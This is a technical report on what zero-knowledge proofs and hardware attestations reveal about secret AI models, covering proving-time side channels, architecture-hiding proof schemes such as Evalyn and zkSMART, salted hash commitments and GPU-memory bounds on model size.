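Many provers compute the sum above with Pippenger's algorithm. *SZKP* (2024) notes that its memory accesses depend on the data. The algorithm cuts each secret number into digits and groups the points by digit. With 16-bit digits, a full-size number of 255 bits has 16 digits and takes up to 16 additions, while an 8-bit number takes one and zero takes none. Small negative numbers are an exception because proof systems count modulo a large prime $p$ and store $-3$ as $p - 3$, which is a full-size number. Unless the software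 treats signs separately, a small negative weight therefore takes far more additions than a small positive one, and the total time depends partly on how many weights or activations are negative.

The effect would be weaker if other steps took up most of the proving time. According to *ZKProphet* (2025), a study of proof generation on graphics processors, one such step, the number-theoretic transform, can take up to 90% of the time once the multiplications are well optimised. If the multiplications account for the remaining tenth, turning half of the full-size values into zeros saves at most 5% of the total. The effect would also be weaker in systems that apply such a transform to the values before committing to them. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that even small changes in the witness then produce highly unstructured numbers, which would leave the prover few zeros or small values to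 skip.

Each proof would also leak only one number, its proving time, which roughly reflects how many values are zero, small or negative. A verifier could send different queries and learn which ones activate more of the network. Fixed weights would add the same amount of time to every proof, and the verifier could hardly separate that from the effect of the model's size. If the prover commits to the weights once in advance, they may not affect the part of later proving times that depends on values. The verifier could most plausibly use the leak for fingerprinting, such as telling apart two known versions of a model that share an architecture.

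All of this is inferred from how provers work. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of value-dependent proving time for a neural network, though it is hard to be sure in such a young field.

Secret values can also change the number of steps in a computation. zkSecurity's audit finding *Non-unified Curve Addition May Leak Information about Addends* describes a routine whose cycle count depends on which formula its inputs require. The verifier can see this count. The auditors thought the routine might handle only public values in practice, but recommended padding the count to a fixed number if it doesn't. A language model that stops early on easy questions would have the same problem on a larger scale, because both the trace and the proving time would depend on the hidden computation.

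### How proving time follows the size of the computation

In *Benchmarking CNN Components in EZKL*, Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues measured how proving time depends on size. They used EZKL, an open-source system that turns neural networks into circuits and proves them with a version of the Halo2 proof system. They ran 26 experiments on one workstation with a 14-core processor: eight layer types at two precision settings, four runs on dense layers of different sizes, and six on small image classifiers. The table gives their averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

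| Layer or network | Constraints | Proving time (s) | Microseconds per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (matrix multiplication) | 19,072 | 1.78 | 93 |
| Polynomial activation | 65,536 | 4.66 | 71 |
| Tanh activation | 65,536 | 5.06 | 77 |
| SiLU activation | 67,584 | 5.16 | 76 |
| ReLU activation | 96,256 | 5.19 | 54 |
| Average pooling | 1,884,162 | 82.71 | 44 |
| Batch normalisation | 2,097,152 | 137.15 | 65 |
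| Max pooling | 2,310,144 | 260.80 | 113 |
| CNN-Strided (whole network) | 1,144,660 | 69.8 | 61 |
| CNN-Mixed (whole network) | 5,277,528 | 291.1 | 55 |
| CNN-Poly (whole network) | 5,531,480 | 288.8 | 52 |

The slowest layer takes 146 times as long as the fastest, mostly because its circuit is 121 times as large. Time per constraint varies by a factor of only 2.6. The type of layer also affects the time. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, takes more than three times as long as average pooling, although it has only 23% more constraints.

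Proving time is a poor guide to the number of parameters. A ReLU layer, which has no weights, took almost three times as long to prove as the dense layer. An observer needs to know what kind of network it is to estimate the number of parameters from the proving time.

Raising the precision setting changed the average time by only 0.2% and left the circuits the same size, which Akor and colleagues attribute to EZKL's automatic calibration. The experiment doesn't settle whether secret values affect the time, because it did not vary the weights or activations independently, and the time ratios had a standard deviation of 8%, enough to hide a difference like the 1.9% in Penumbra.

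### From delay to size

Across all 26 experiments, proving time grew roughly as the number of constraints to the power 0.89. A verifier who has the same hardware and software can time a known circuit with $C_0$ constraints and then estimate the size $C$ of a hidden one:

$$C \approx C_0 \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{1/0.89},$$

where $t_0$ and $t$ are the two proving times. Suppose the verifier calibrates on CNN-Strided and then receives a proof from CNN-Mixed after 291.1 seconds. The formula gives 5.7 million constraints, 8% too many. For CNN-Poly the error is 2%. This is a favourable test, because these networks were among the data behind the exponent.

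The estimate is much worse when the hidden circuit is of another kind. For the max-pooling layer, the same calibration gives 5.0 million constraints, 2.2 times the actual 2.3 million. The general exponent can also give a poor estimate within one layer type. When Akor and colleagues made a dense layer's circuit 50 times larger, proving took only 15.4 times as long. From that ratio, the formula would estimate that the circuit had grown only 22-fold.

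Proving time can reveal differences between models that proof length does not. CNN-Strided, CNN-Mixed and CNN-Poly have proofs of almost the same length, between 478.7 and 478.9 kilobytes, but CNN-Strided is about four times as fast to prove as the other two. CNN-Mixed and CNN-Poly use different activation functions, yet their proving times differ by less than 1%. An observer can therefore use proving time to estimate a network's rough size, but can learn little from it about which layers the network contains.

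The delay the verifier measures includes network time, any queue, and the run of the model itself, as well as proving time. The verifier also has to know how many machines share the work. If a prover divides the job perfectly among eight machines and the verifier assumes there is one, the formula underestimates the circuit's size by a factor of about ten. The verifier must also know which parts of the hardware do the work. The test workstation had three graphics cards, but EZKL used less than 5% of their capacity.

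A verifier can remove some of this uncertainty by comparing how long the proofs for its own queries take. If the circuit grows with the length of the prompt, the difference in time between one prompt and another twice as long excludes the fixed overheads. A short delay is also stronger evidence than a long one, because a prover can always wait before sending a proof but can't finish faster than its hardware allows. A fast reply therefore sets an upper limit on the size of the computation.

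### What constant-time code, schedules and batches leave exposed

The time a constant-time prover takes doesn't depend on secret values, but it still depends on the size of the computation. Mukherjee and colleagues rewrote some of the arithmetic libraries in constant time and found that this need not slow the libraries down much. But their result covers only basic arithmetic, and a prover that also stops skipping zeros and small numbers could slow down much more on a neural network, where such values are common. Developers don't always consider this protection worthwhile. An NCC Group audit (2021) of code for the Horizen blockchain did not examine timing leaks in detail because the developers were not concerned about them.

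A random delay helps only against an observer with few measurements. Tramèr rejects this fix for cryptocurrency wallets because an attacker can repeat the measurement and average out the randomness. With a random delay of up to a minute, the average over 100 proofs of the same kind is accurate to within about two seconds.

He recommends a fixed schedule. Monero's wallet used to finish its work, sleep for a fixed time and then request new data, so the gap between requests revealed how long the work had taken. A wallet that wakes at the start of every minute doesn't reveal this, as long as it finishes its work within the minute.

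For proofs, releasing results on a fixed clock schedule is not enough, because the verifier decides when the work starts. Suppose the prover releases finished proofs every five minutes. A verifier can send a query 200 seconds before a release, see whether the proof is included, and then try a longer or shorter interval. If proving time is steady and under five minutes, about nine queries determine it to within a second. The prover should instead release each proof a fixed time after the query. With a delay of 300 seconds, all three of Akor and colleagues' networks would show the same timing, but CNN-Strided's proof would take more than four times as long to arrive. The verifier would still learn that proving takes at most 300 seconds on the prover's hardware, and a single late proof would show that it sometimes takes longer.

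Batching, in which the prover collects many queries and delivers their proofs together, hides the time each query takes. The time for the whole batch still reveals the average if the verifier knows how many queries it contains. A verifier who sends most of the queries can also fill one batch with short prompts and the next with long ones, and compare their times. If the prover is always busy, the number of proofs it completes per day shows how much hardware time each one takes on average, however they are grouped.

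## Proofs that hide the architecture

A fixed delay can hide how long a proof takes, but it doesn't hide an architecture that the verifier can read from the circuit. To keep the layers secret too, the prover has to include the architecture in the witness, along with the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists hiding the architecture as a separate goal from hiding the input or the weights.

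Let $\mathcal{F}_N$ be an allowed class of models, such as all convolutional networks up to some size $N$. The prover publishes a commitment $c$ once. For each query $x$ it returns an output $y$ and proves that it knows a model $f$ and a random number $r$ with

$$c = \text{Commit}(f; r), \qquad f \in \mathcal{F}_N, \qquad f(x) = y.$$

Here $f$ stands for the whole model, architecture and weights together, and $r$ keeps anyone from recognising $f$ from its commitment. The verifier learns that some model in the class produced $y$, and that the same model answered every query made against $c$. It should not learn which model, or how the layers connect. Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir (2021), in *Efficient Functional Commitments*, call such a scheme a function-hiding functional commitment. Their suggested uses include bail decisions and credit scores, where the operator of a secret process wants to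 show that the process treats everyone alike.

### Universal circuits

The generic way to hide a computation is to run it on a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size. In the definition that Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, use, the universal circuit $UC_n$ takes the ordinary input $x$ and a string of control bits $p_C$, and

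$$UC_n(p_C, x) = C(x)$$

for every circuit $C$ with at most $n$ inputs and gates. Some of its parts are universal gates, which the control bits can turn into any two-input gate. The others are switches that carry each value to the gate that needs it, for example by passing two wires straight through or crossing them. In a zero-knowledge proof, $UC_n$ serves as the public circuit and the control bits join the witness. The verifier then sees the same circuit whatever the model is.

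The switches make a universal circuit much larger than the circuit it hides. A gate may take its input from any of up to $n$ earlier wires, and specifying which one takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so any universal circuit needs at least some constant multiple of $n \log n$ parts. Liu and colleagues need about $12\,n \log n$ gates, of which $3\,n \log n$ are AND gates, and they prove that designs of their type need at least $2.95\,n \log n$ AND gates. For a circuit of a billion gates, the logarithm is about 30, so the universal circuit has about 360 billion gates. A language model needs far more than a billion gates, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers once takes a few hundred.

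Larger building blocks reduce the amount of switching. *Breaking the Size Barrier* (Disser, Günther and colleagues, 2023) replaces two-input gates with small lookup tables, which makes universal circuits 1.12 to 2.18 times smaller for common functions. A variant is up to 1.45 times smaller again but reveals how many inputs and outputs each table has. These savings are small compared with a factor of 360, but neural networks allow much larger blocks because one matrix multiplication can stand for billions of gates.

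### R1CS, and why a hidden circuit needs a second proof

Most architecture-hiding schemes start from a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), a standard way of writing a computation as a list of multiplications. Take a toy model that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ and squares the result. With $t$ for the intermediate value, it has two lines:

$$w \cdot x = t$$
$$t \cdot t = y$$

To turn this into R1CS, the prover puts all the values into one list, $z = (x, y, w, t)$, and writes three matrices with one row per line. Each row picks out the values that the line uses:

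$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The computation is correct if $(Az) \circ (Bz) = Cz$, where $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For $x = 3$ and $w = 2$ the list is $z = (3, 36, 2, 6)$. Then $Az = (2, 6)$, $Bz = (3, 6)$ and $Cz = (6, 36)$, so the check passes.

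The matrices specify how the values in the list are combined. If the second row of $B$ selected $w$ instead of $t$, the model would compute $w^2x$ rather than a square. Ordinary schemes publish $A$, $B$ and $C$, but a scheme that hides the architecture has the prover commit to them instead.

Hiding the matrices gives a dishonest prover a new way to cheat. Suppose its second line is secretly $y \cdot y = t$. For $x = 18$ and $w = 2$, $t$ is 36, and both $y = 6$ and $y = -6$ pass the check. The prover could return whichever answer it preferred, and the verifier couldn't tell that the other would also have passed. Mohnblatt's *Functional Commitments* illustrates the same problem with the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 100$, which allows both $y = 10$ and $y = -10$ when $x = 0$.

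Boneh and colleagues solve this with a proof of function relation, which shows that the committed equations allow exactly one output for each input. One sufficient condition is that every line computes one new value from values already fixed. The toy model meets this condition once the prover has committed to $w$, since the first line gives $t$ and the second gives $y$. The dishonest version fails because $y$ appears on the left before any line has computed it.

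Their design uses the verification key itself as the commitment to the model. Mohnblatt explains that this required new variants of two widely used proof systems, PLONK and Marlin, so that the keys hide the circuit too. An observer can no longer match the key against a list of candidate architectures.

A proof of function relation doesn't rule out a circuit rigged in the bank's favour. *Revealable Functional Commitments* (Namboothiry) partly addresses this by letting the prover open a chosen set of equations and prove that no hidden equation uses certain values in them. A government with a secret bail algorithm could then show that a defendant's name, race and gender go only into a published hash function. The same method could show a regulator one component of a model, but that component would no longer be secret.

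These general-purpose schemes now have short proofs. In *Improving Function-Hiding Functional Commitments*, Daza, Montes and Ràfols report proofs of less than 1.6 kilobytes, over ten times smaller than in earlier constructions. For neural networks, the difficulty is how much work the prover has to do. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, so a direct translation into R1CS has $n^3$ rows, more than a billion for $n = 1{,}024$. *The Spartan zkSNARK framework* notes that proving time in Spartan, one of the proof systems for R1CS, grows at least in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the R1CS matrices.

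### Parametrised R1CS

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, tackle this cost for convolutional networks. They generalise R1CS to a parametrised form, pR1CS, in which a prover can commit to an architecture more cheaply. A proof then goes as follows:

1. The prover writes the network as pR1CS equations, which encode its architecture.
2. It commits to these equations and to the weights.
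3. It proves that the committed architecture is valid, using a proof of function relation designed for pR1CS.
4. For each input, it proves that the output satisfies the committed equations.

The parameters may well be random numbers that the verifier supplies after the prover has committed. Random numbers are the usual way to shorten a check of matrix multiplication. To test whether $PQ = R$, a verifier can pick a random vector $v$ and compare $P(Qv)$ with $Rv$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, and a wrong $R$ almost certainly fails. Guo and colleagues report that a matrix multiplication is at least three times faster to prove in pR1CS than in conventional R1CS.

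They tested the whole scheme on VGG16, an image classifier, with 64 inputs proved together. The prover took 30% longer than the best earlier scheme for convolutional networks, a 2023 scheme that reveals the architecture. It was 2.3 times faster than zkCNN, a 2021 scheme that also reveals the architecture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests a fundamental tension between efficiency and architecture privacy, because a prover that hides the structure has fewer chances to optimise for it. These results suggest that hiding the architecture slows the prover only a little, at least for convolutional networks.

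The overhead for a single query could exceed 30%, because the work that depends only on the architecture need not grow with the number of inputs, and a batch of 64 shares it across all of them. The scheme also focuses on convolutional networks, so the figure provides little evidence about the overhead for a language model's attention layers.

### Evalyn and the proof of a proof

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents Evalyn, which handles a broader class of networks, namely any that the prover can write as a graph of matrix operations. In the first of Evalyn's two stages, the prover starts at the output and works back to the weights.

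1. The prover commits to the weights and to the graph.
2. To check an output matrix $Y$, the protocol picks random vectors $a$ and $b$, and the prover claims a value for the single number $a^\top Y b$. A wrong $Y$ would almost certainly give a different number.
3. Suppose $Y = WX$, where $W$ holds weights and $X$ is the output of the layer before. Then $a^\top Y b$ is the product of the row $a^\top W$ and the column $Xb$. The prover folds these two lists in half again and again, much as in the sumcheck protocol. After $\log_2 n$ rounds, two smaller claims remain, one about $a^\top W r$ and one about $s^\top X b$, where the vectors $r$ and $s$ come from the random numbers used in the folding.
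4. The prover settles the claim about $W$ by opening its commitment. The claim about $X$ has the same form as the one in step 2, so the prover repeats the procedure on the previous layer until it reaches the input.

In his doctoral thesis, *zkSNARKs for matrix computations*, Cong (2025) points out that passing the random vectors down from layer to layer saves a great deal of work, because the prover never has to commit to $X$ or similar intermediate results.

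The record of this first stage contains a group of messages for each matrix operation, so a verifier who read it could count the layers. In the second stage, the prover keeps the record secret and uses it as the witness for a second proof. This proof shows that the prover has a record that follows the committed graph and passes every check. The verifier reads only this second proof, which is much shorter than the record.

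For $M$ operations on $n \times n$ matrices, the prover's time grows as $Mn^2$, while proof length and checking time grow as $\log(Mn)$. The code published with *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* includes a test on a network with about 1.07 billion parameters. Each of its 1,024 identical layers multiplies by a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, adds a bias and applies a sigmoid function. On a cloud server with 64 virtual processors and 8-bit weights, the prover took 2,091 seconds, or about 35 minutes. The proof was 98.84 kilobytes long and took 0.17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights took another 1,277 seconds and committing to the structure took 747, but a prover can reuse both commitments.

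| Stage of the proof | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to auxiliary values | 733 | 35% |
| Working back from the output to the weights | 219 | 10% |
| Proof of the proof | 775 | 37% |
| Proving that the random numbers are genuine | 338 | 16% |
| Opening the commitments | 25 | 1% |

The fourth row results from hiding the record. In a proof without live interaction, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing the messages so far, and a verifier would normally repeat the hashing. A verifier who can't see the messages instead needs a proof that the prover hashed them correctly. The two steps in the second stage together take 53% of the time. They could probably run faster, because this version of the code doesn't parallelize them.

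### zkSMART

*Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026), by Evalyn's four designers, presents zkSMART, a system that uses R1CS again and avoids the proof of a proof. Its version is called high-dimensional R1CS, and each entry of the list $z$ is in effect a matrix instead of a number. The toy model's two lines, $w \cdot x = t$ and $t \cdot t = y$, keep their form if the letters stand for matrices and the dot for matrix multiplication. The wiring matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ also keep their form.

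The wiring matrices therefore grow with the number of matrices in the network, not with the number of weights. The example model from the introduction, with 80 layers and 64 billion parameters, has 480 weight matrices. Including all the intermediate results, the list would have perhaps a few thousand entries. Ordinary R1CS needs at least 64 billion rows per token for the same model.

A proof in zkSMART has these steps:

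1. The prover writes the network as a circuit of $M$ matrix operations. Cong's thesis explains how to express rounding and activation functions as matrix equations too.
2. It encodes the connections in $A$, $B$ and $C$, which are sparse, meaning that almost all their entries are zero.
3. It commits to the wiring and to the matrices in the list, including the intermediate results.
4. It proves that the committed wiring picks out the right matrices for each line, with a method whose cost depends on the non-zero entries only.
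5. It proves that the multiplications on all the lines are correct.

The time and memory zkSMART's prover needs grow as $n^2M$, while proof length and checking time grow as $\log(nM)$. These rates match Evalyn's, but Cong and colleagues report that zkSMART's prover is faster in practice for deep networks. This is a little surprising, since Cong designed Evalyn to avoid zkSMART's computationally demanding commitments to intermediate results. zkSMART is probably faster because it skips the second stage, which took more than half of Evalyn's time in the billion-parameter test. If so, parallelising that stage in Evalyn could remove part of zkSMART's lead.

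### What the verifier can still see

All these schemes hide how a model's parts connect, but most do not fully hide its size. The formal definition allows this. In Namboothiry's version, the simulator receives the length of the circuit's description, so a scheme can reveal that length and still satisfy the definition. In the introduction's terms, the leakage function includes the size.

Some of this leakage is visible in Evalyn's published figures. The code's documentation gives an expected proof length of about 87 kilobytes for a network of 16 layers and 98.84 kilobytes for one of 1,024 layers with the same width. The depth doubles six times from 16 to 1,024, so each doubling adds about 2 kilobytes. An observer who knew the software and the width could estimate the depth to within a factor of about two.

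The proof's length reveals less about the parameter count when the width is unknown, because the length depends on the product $Mn$ while the parameter count grows as $Mn^2$. If two networks have the same product but one is 16 times wider, the wider one has a sixteenth of the operations and 16 times the parameters. The length can still be useful when combined with other evidence. For example, the introduction's two models with 64 billion parameters have 480 matrices of width 8,192 and 1,920 matrices of width 4,096. Their products differ by a factor of two, so their proofs should differ by about 2 kilobytes. Proving time would reveal more about the parameter count, since it grows in direct proportion to $Mn^2$.

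A prover can remove the variation in length by adding dummy operations until every model in the class has the same size. Universal circuits do this by design, because every model runs on the same $UC_n$ and the verifier learns only $n$. Evalyn's test proofs vary in length, so they are not padded to a common depth. zkSMART's stated complexity depends on the model's own $n$ and $M$, so its proofs should also vary in length unless the prover adds dummy matrices. Guo and colleagues aim to hide the layers, kernels, strides and residual connections, but they do not list the total size.

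The setup can reveal a size here, as it does in ordinary schemes. Functional commitments have a public maximum size $N$, and the second stage of Evalyn's test code uses Groth16, which needs a separate setup for each circuit. If the second-stage circuit is only as large as one model's record requires, the setup data reveal roughly how long the record is. A developer could avoid this by building the circuit for the largest allowed model.

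The verifier also knows the allowed class of models. If a scheme covers only convolutional networks, the verifier learns from a proof that the model is convolutional, which could be useful to a rival if the developer had not disclosed it. A wider class reveals less, but it also gives the verifier less assurance about what kind of model it is. Anchuri and colleagues instead make the architecture public, and their proofs take milliseconds.

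The reported tests of these schemes all use models far smaller than a frontier model. VGG16 has about 500 megabytes of parameters (Fiore 2024), or some 125 million at four bytes each, and versions for small images have far fewer. Evalyn's largest test has 1.07 billion parameters in identical layers, and Cong and colleagues say zkSMART scales to about a billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. If Evalyn's time and memory use kept growing in proportion to parameter count, one pass of a dense model that size would take the same server about 15 days and some 55 terabytes of memory.

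A prover could save memory by cutting the network into blocks with a separate commitment between them, as the documentation for Evalyn suggests. But every cut makes the proof longer and slower to check, so its length would also reveal roughly how many blocks there are.

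## What a hardware attestation discloses

In hardware-based verification, the verifier receives a signed attestation instead of a proof. The attestation contains no weights, and a small model and a large one on the same server can have attestations of the same length. But it describes the server in enough detail for the verifier to infer an upper limit on the model's size. If it also includes a hash of the weights, the verifier may be able to identify the model.

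### The fields of an attestation

In a server whose main processor controls eight H200s (NVIDIA data-centre GPUs), the processor and each GPU have their own signing keys, so the verifier receives a bundle of nine signed reports. Some servers add reports for the switches that connect the GPUs. The fields differ between manufacturers, but a typical bundle contains the following.

| Field | Contents | What a verifier can learn |
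|---|---|---|
| Device identity | A public key, usually unique to one chip, with the manufacturer's certificate | Whether two attestations come from the same machine |
| Device model | Product codes | Memory and speed |
| Firmware versions | Version numbers for the processor's and the GPUs' firmware | How recently the operator updated the machine |
| Boot measurement | Hashes of the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and start-up settings | The operating system, and sometimes the number of virtual processors |
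| Code measurement | A hash of the program that serves the model | The serving software, if it is public |
| Security settings | Whether memory protection is on and debugging is off | Nothing about the model |
| Free field | The verifier's random challenge, the enclave's public key and anything else the software adds | The model, if the software adds a recognisable hash |
| Number of GPU reports | One report per GPU | Total GPU memory |

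Most of these fields protect the verifier. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation system that relies on them. The challenge shows that the report is fresh. The public key ensures that the verifier's encrypted connection ends inside the attested enclave and not at another machine with a valid report. A GPU's report can show that the chip is a genuine H100 in confidential-computing mode, and the private chat system in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) uses it for this purpose.

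A boot measurement can indirectly reveal how many virtual processors a virtual machine has. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a widely used enclave technology, the measurement is a hash that covers the starting state of every virtual processor. A verifier who has the boot image can compute the expected hash for 8, 16 or 32 processors and see which one matches.

Device identities can reveal how many servers a provider has. Suppose a verifier collects attestations from 50 different servers on one day and 50 on the next, and 10 servers appear on both days. If the provider assigns sessions at random, it has about $50 \times 50 / 10 = 250$ servers. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that many machines share, which removes this clue from the processor's report but not from the GPUs' reports.

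The product code distinguishes the H100 from the H200, which use the same processor design but have 80 and 141 gigabytes of memory, respectively. A verifier who knows only the chip design can tell the memory size only to within a factor of 1.8.

According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If it happens only then, it reveals nothing about individual queries, whereas a zero-knowledge prover makes a new proof for each answer.

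### The measurement dilemma

A code measurement is typically a 48-byte string that looks random. To interpret it, the verifier needs to know which hash the right code would produce. Without that hash, as Trask and colleagues point out, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software.

Their solution is a reproducible build, a way of compiling public source code that gives everyone exactly the same file. Any verifier can then rebuild the software and compare hashes, or rely on someone else who has done so. A single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. Developers can achieve this for large packages. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the security company OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its software for protecting model weights matched across 5,948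 files.

Serving code can reveal a model's architecture as fully as a circuit does, because it has to apply the model's layers in the right order. A developer who keeps the code secret must have a third party vouch for its hash.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the third-party approach. The parties agree on measured builds without full access to each other's source code. A key-release authority holds the approved hashes and sends the model's decryption key only to an enclave whose attestation matches one of them. The verifier learns that the build is on the approved list, but has to trust whoever approved it. NVIDIA warns that the hardware does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider or a compromised key-release administrator. For deployments that need more assurance, it suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds, so someone other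 than the developer still has to see the code.

Trask and colleagues propose disclosing part of the code. Even a secret program is built from operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays. The developer blacks out the sensitive passages, and the enclave checks that these call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the test questions. The evaluator can be less sure that the code runs the right model, because a smaller model would use the same permitted operations. A short list can also reveal something about the model. For example, an operation that assigns tokens to experts would suggest a mixture-of-experts model. A developer can avoid this by allowing every harmless operation in a standard library.

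In August 2026, Google tried the approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary language model. AVERI, an AI verification institute and one of Google's partners, supplied unpublished safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. But replacing Gemini's proprietary components with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that neither inspection nor the allow-list covered all of the code.

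Outsiders could not reproduce Google's operating-system builds either, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own service also verified and signed the attestation. Trask and colleagues write that an enclave's guarantees hold as long as the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer don't collude against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested, so AVERI still had to trust it a good deal. The pilot suggests that deep audits still face technical obstacles, at least for models with unusual code, although OpenMined, the non-profit behind the pilot's software, argues that the remaining obstacle is institutional design.

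A generic loader, like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, avoids part of the dilemma. Its code is public, and the architecture arrives later as encrypted data. This works as long as the loader supports every operation the model needs. If a developer invents a new kind of attention, someone has to add it to the public code, where rivals can read it.

### Recognising a model from its hash

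A hash conceals data only if nobody can guess the data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, hash the file and add the result to a dictionary of known models. If a provider sells such a model as its own and its enclave's attestation includes an unsalted hash of the weights (a hash of the file alone), a customer can identify the model by looking up the hash in that dictionary.

Changing a single weight gives an unrelated hash, so even a lightly retrained copy won't match the original. But if the enclave hashes each file separately, files the provider didn't change, such as the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), will still match. The number of hashes also shows how many files there are.

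An unsalted hash can hide a model's weights because nobody can guess them, but it may not hide secrets that have far fewer possible values. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* presents Laminator, a system whose attestation of a training run contains separate hashes of the model, the training settings and the architecture. If a developer records the architecture in a standard format and hashes it without a salt, a rival can hash every plausible architecture and look for a match. With 200 possible depths, 256 widths, 100 feed-forward sizes and 100 vocabulary sizes, there are 512 million candidates, which a processor core computing five million hashes per second can test in under two minutes. Laminator's attestation of a test result also contains a hash of the score. A score on 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible values, so an unsalted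 hash would not hide it.

An unsalted hash also lets an observer compare models without identifying them. If the hash stays the same from March to September, the developer has not updated the model. If two products at different prices have the same hash, they use the same weights. The regulator in the loan example needs this information to confirm that the bank still uses the approved version. A rival could use the same hash to track when the bank updates its model.

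### Salted commitments

The usual remedy is to hash the model together with a long random number, the salt:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, M).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $M$ is the model, $r$ is a secret salt of, say, 256 bits, and $\|$ denotes concatenation. An observer who suspects a particular model can't test that guess without also guessing $r$. The enclave computes $c$ after loading the weights and places it in the attestation's free field, which holds 64 bytes on both AMD's and Intel's systems.

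The developer's choice of salt determines who can compare commitments. With a permanent salt, $c$ stays the same until the model changes, so everyone who sees $c$ can tell when that happens. A different salt for each verifier lets the regulator follow the bank's model over time but prevents two verifiers from comparing commitments to learn that they are checking the same model. With a new salt for every session, even the regulator can't tell whether the model has changed, unless the enclave also certifies that two commitments contain the same weights.

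Salting doesn't work for the boot and code measurements. A developer could add a random file to the software image to make its hash unrecognisable, but then a verifier couldn't match the hash to public source code either. Developers therefore need to keep secrets out of the measured image and load them afterwards.

### Certifying only a property

A verifier often needs to know just one fact about a model, such as its score on a test. In property attestation, the enclave runs a public measuring program on the secret model and signs the result. Asokan describes the process:

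1. Someone requests an operation, such as an evaluation, and specifies its inputs.
2. The enclave performs the operation and measures the inputs and outputs.
3. The hardware signs these measurements together with the identity of the measuring program.
4. A verifier checks the signed statement, possibly much later and without contacting the enclave.

The measuring program contains no secrets, so its developer can publish the source code and make the build reproducible. The program still has to run the secret model, either through a generic loader or with serving code that raises the measurement dilemma again.

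In Asokan's two systems, attesting an evaluation added little to the running time in most cases. Laminator runs small classifiers on an ordinary processor, and attestation added at most 0.35%. PAL*M, its successor for language models, uses an H100 GPU and has run models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Attestation there added up to 2.6% when the test data were in the enclave's memory and up to 10.11% when they stayed on disk.

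Storing the data on disk adds more overhead because someone could alter them after the enclave has checked them. The enclave therefore has to hash each record as it reads it, using a function that gives the same result whatever order the records are read in. For a statement about the make-up of a whole dataset, this added 68% overhead, but the enclave has to do it only once per dataset. According to Asokan, the zero-knowledge alternative takes about 13 minutes for a single answer from a language model.

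Both systems also sign a hash of the model, so the verifier learns which model has the property. A salted commitment could replace that hash when the model's identity is secret.

The attested property can itself reveal the model's size. A statement that the model has fewer than 900 billion parameters reveals at most one bit. But a verifier who can choose a new threshold after each answer needs five questions to place the model in one of the 24 steps of 10% between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters. The parties therefore have to agree on the whole set of questions in advance.

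### The largest model that fits

The number and type of GPUs limit the model's size because the weights normally have to fit in GPU memory. If there are $g$ GPUs with $m$ bytes of memory each, $w$ bytes are in use as working memory, and each parameter takes $b$ bytes, the number of parameters $N$ satisfies

$$N \le \frac{g \cdot m - w}{b}.$$

*GLM-5.2*, the hosting company ThakiCloud's guide to running a large open-weight model, lists 141 gigabytes of memory for an H200, so eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes. The table shows the largest model that fits in that memory, first with no working memory and then with an illustrative 200 gigabytes set aside for intermediate values and the stored context of users' conversations.

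| Number format | No working memory | 200 GB of working memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 564 billion | 464 billion |
| 8 bits | 1.13 trillion | 0.93 trillion |
| 4 bits | 2.26 trillion | 1.86 trillion |

A verifier who doesn't know the number format has to assume the smallest plausible one, which gives the highest upper limit on the model's parameter count. The hardware doesn't set a corresponding lower limit. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 7 gigabytes at 8 bits and runs on the same server, and an operator might well use all eight GPUs to serve it to many customers at once.

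The ceiling also depends on a few assumptions. A prover can keep some weights in the main processor's memory and copy them to the GPUs as needed, though this can slow the model enough for a verifier to notice. It can also split the model across several servers and show the attestation for only one. The verifier can rule this out if it has checked that the serving code reports every GPU it uses. A prover with a stolen signing key could invent the whole report. As Help Net Security notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware.

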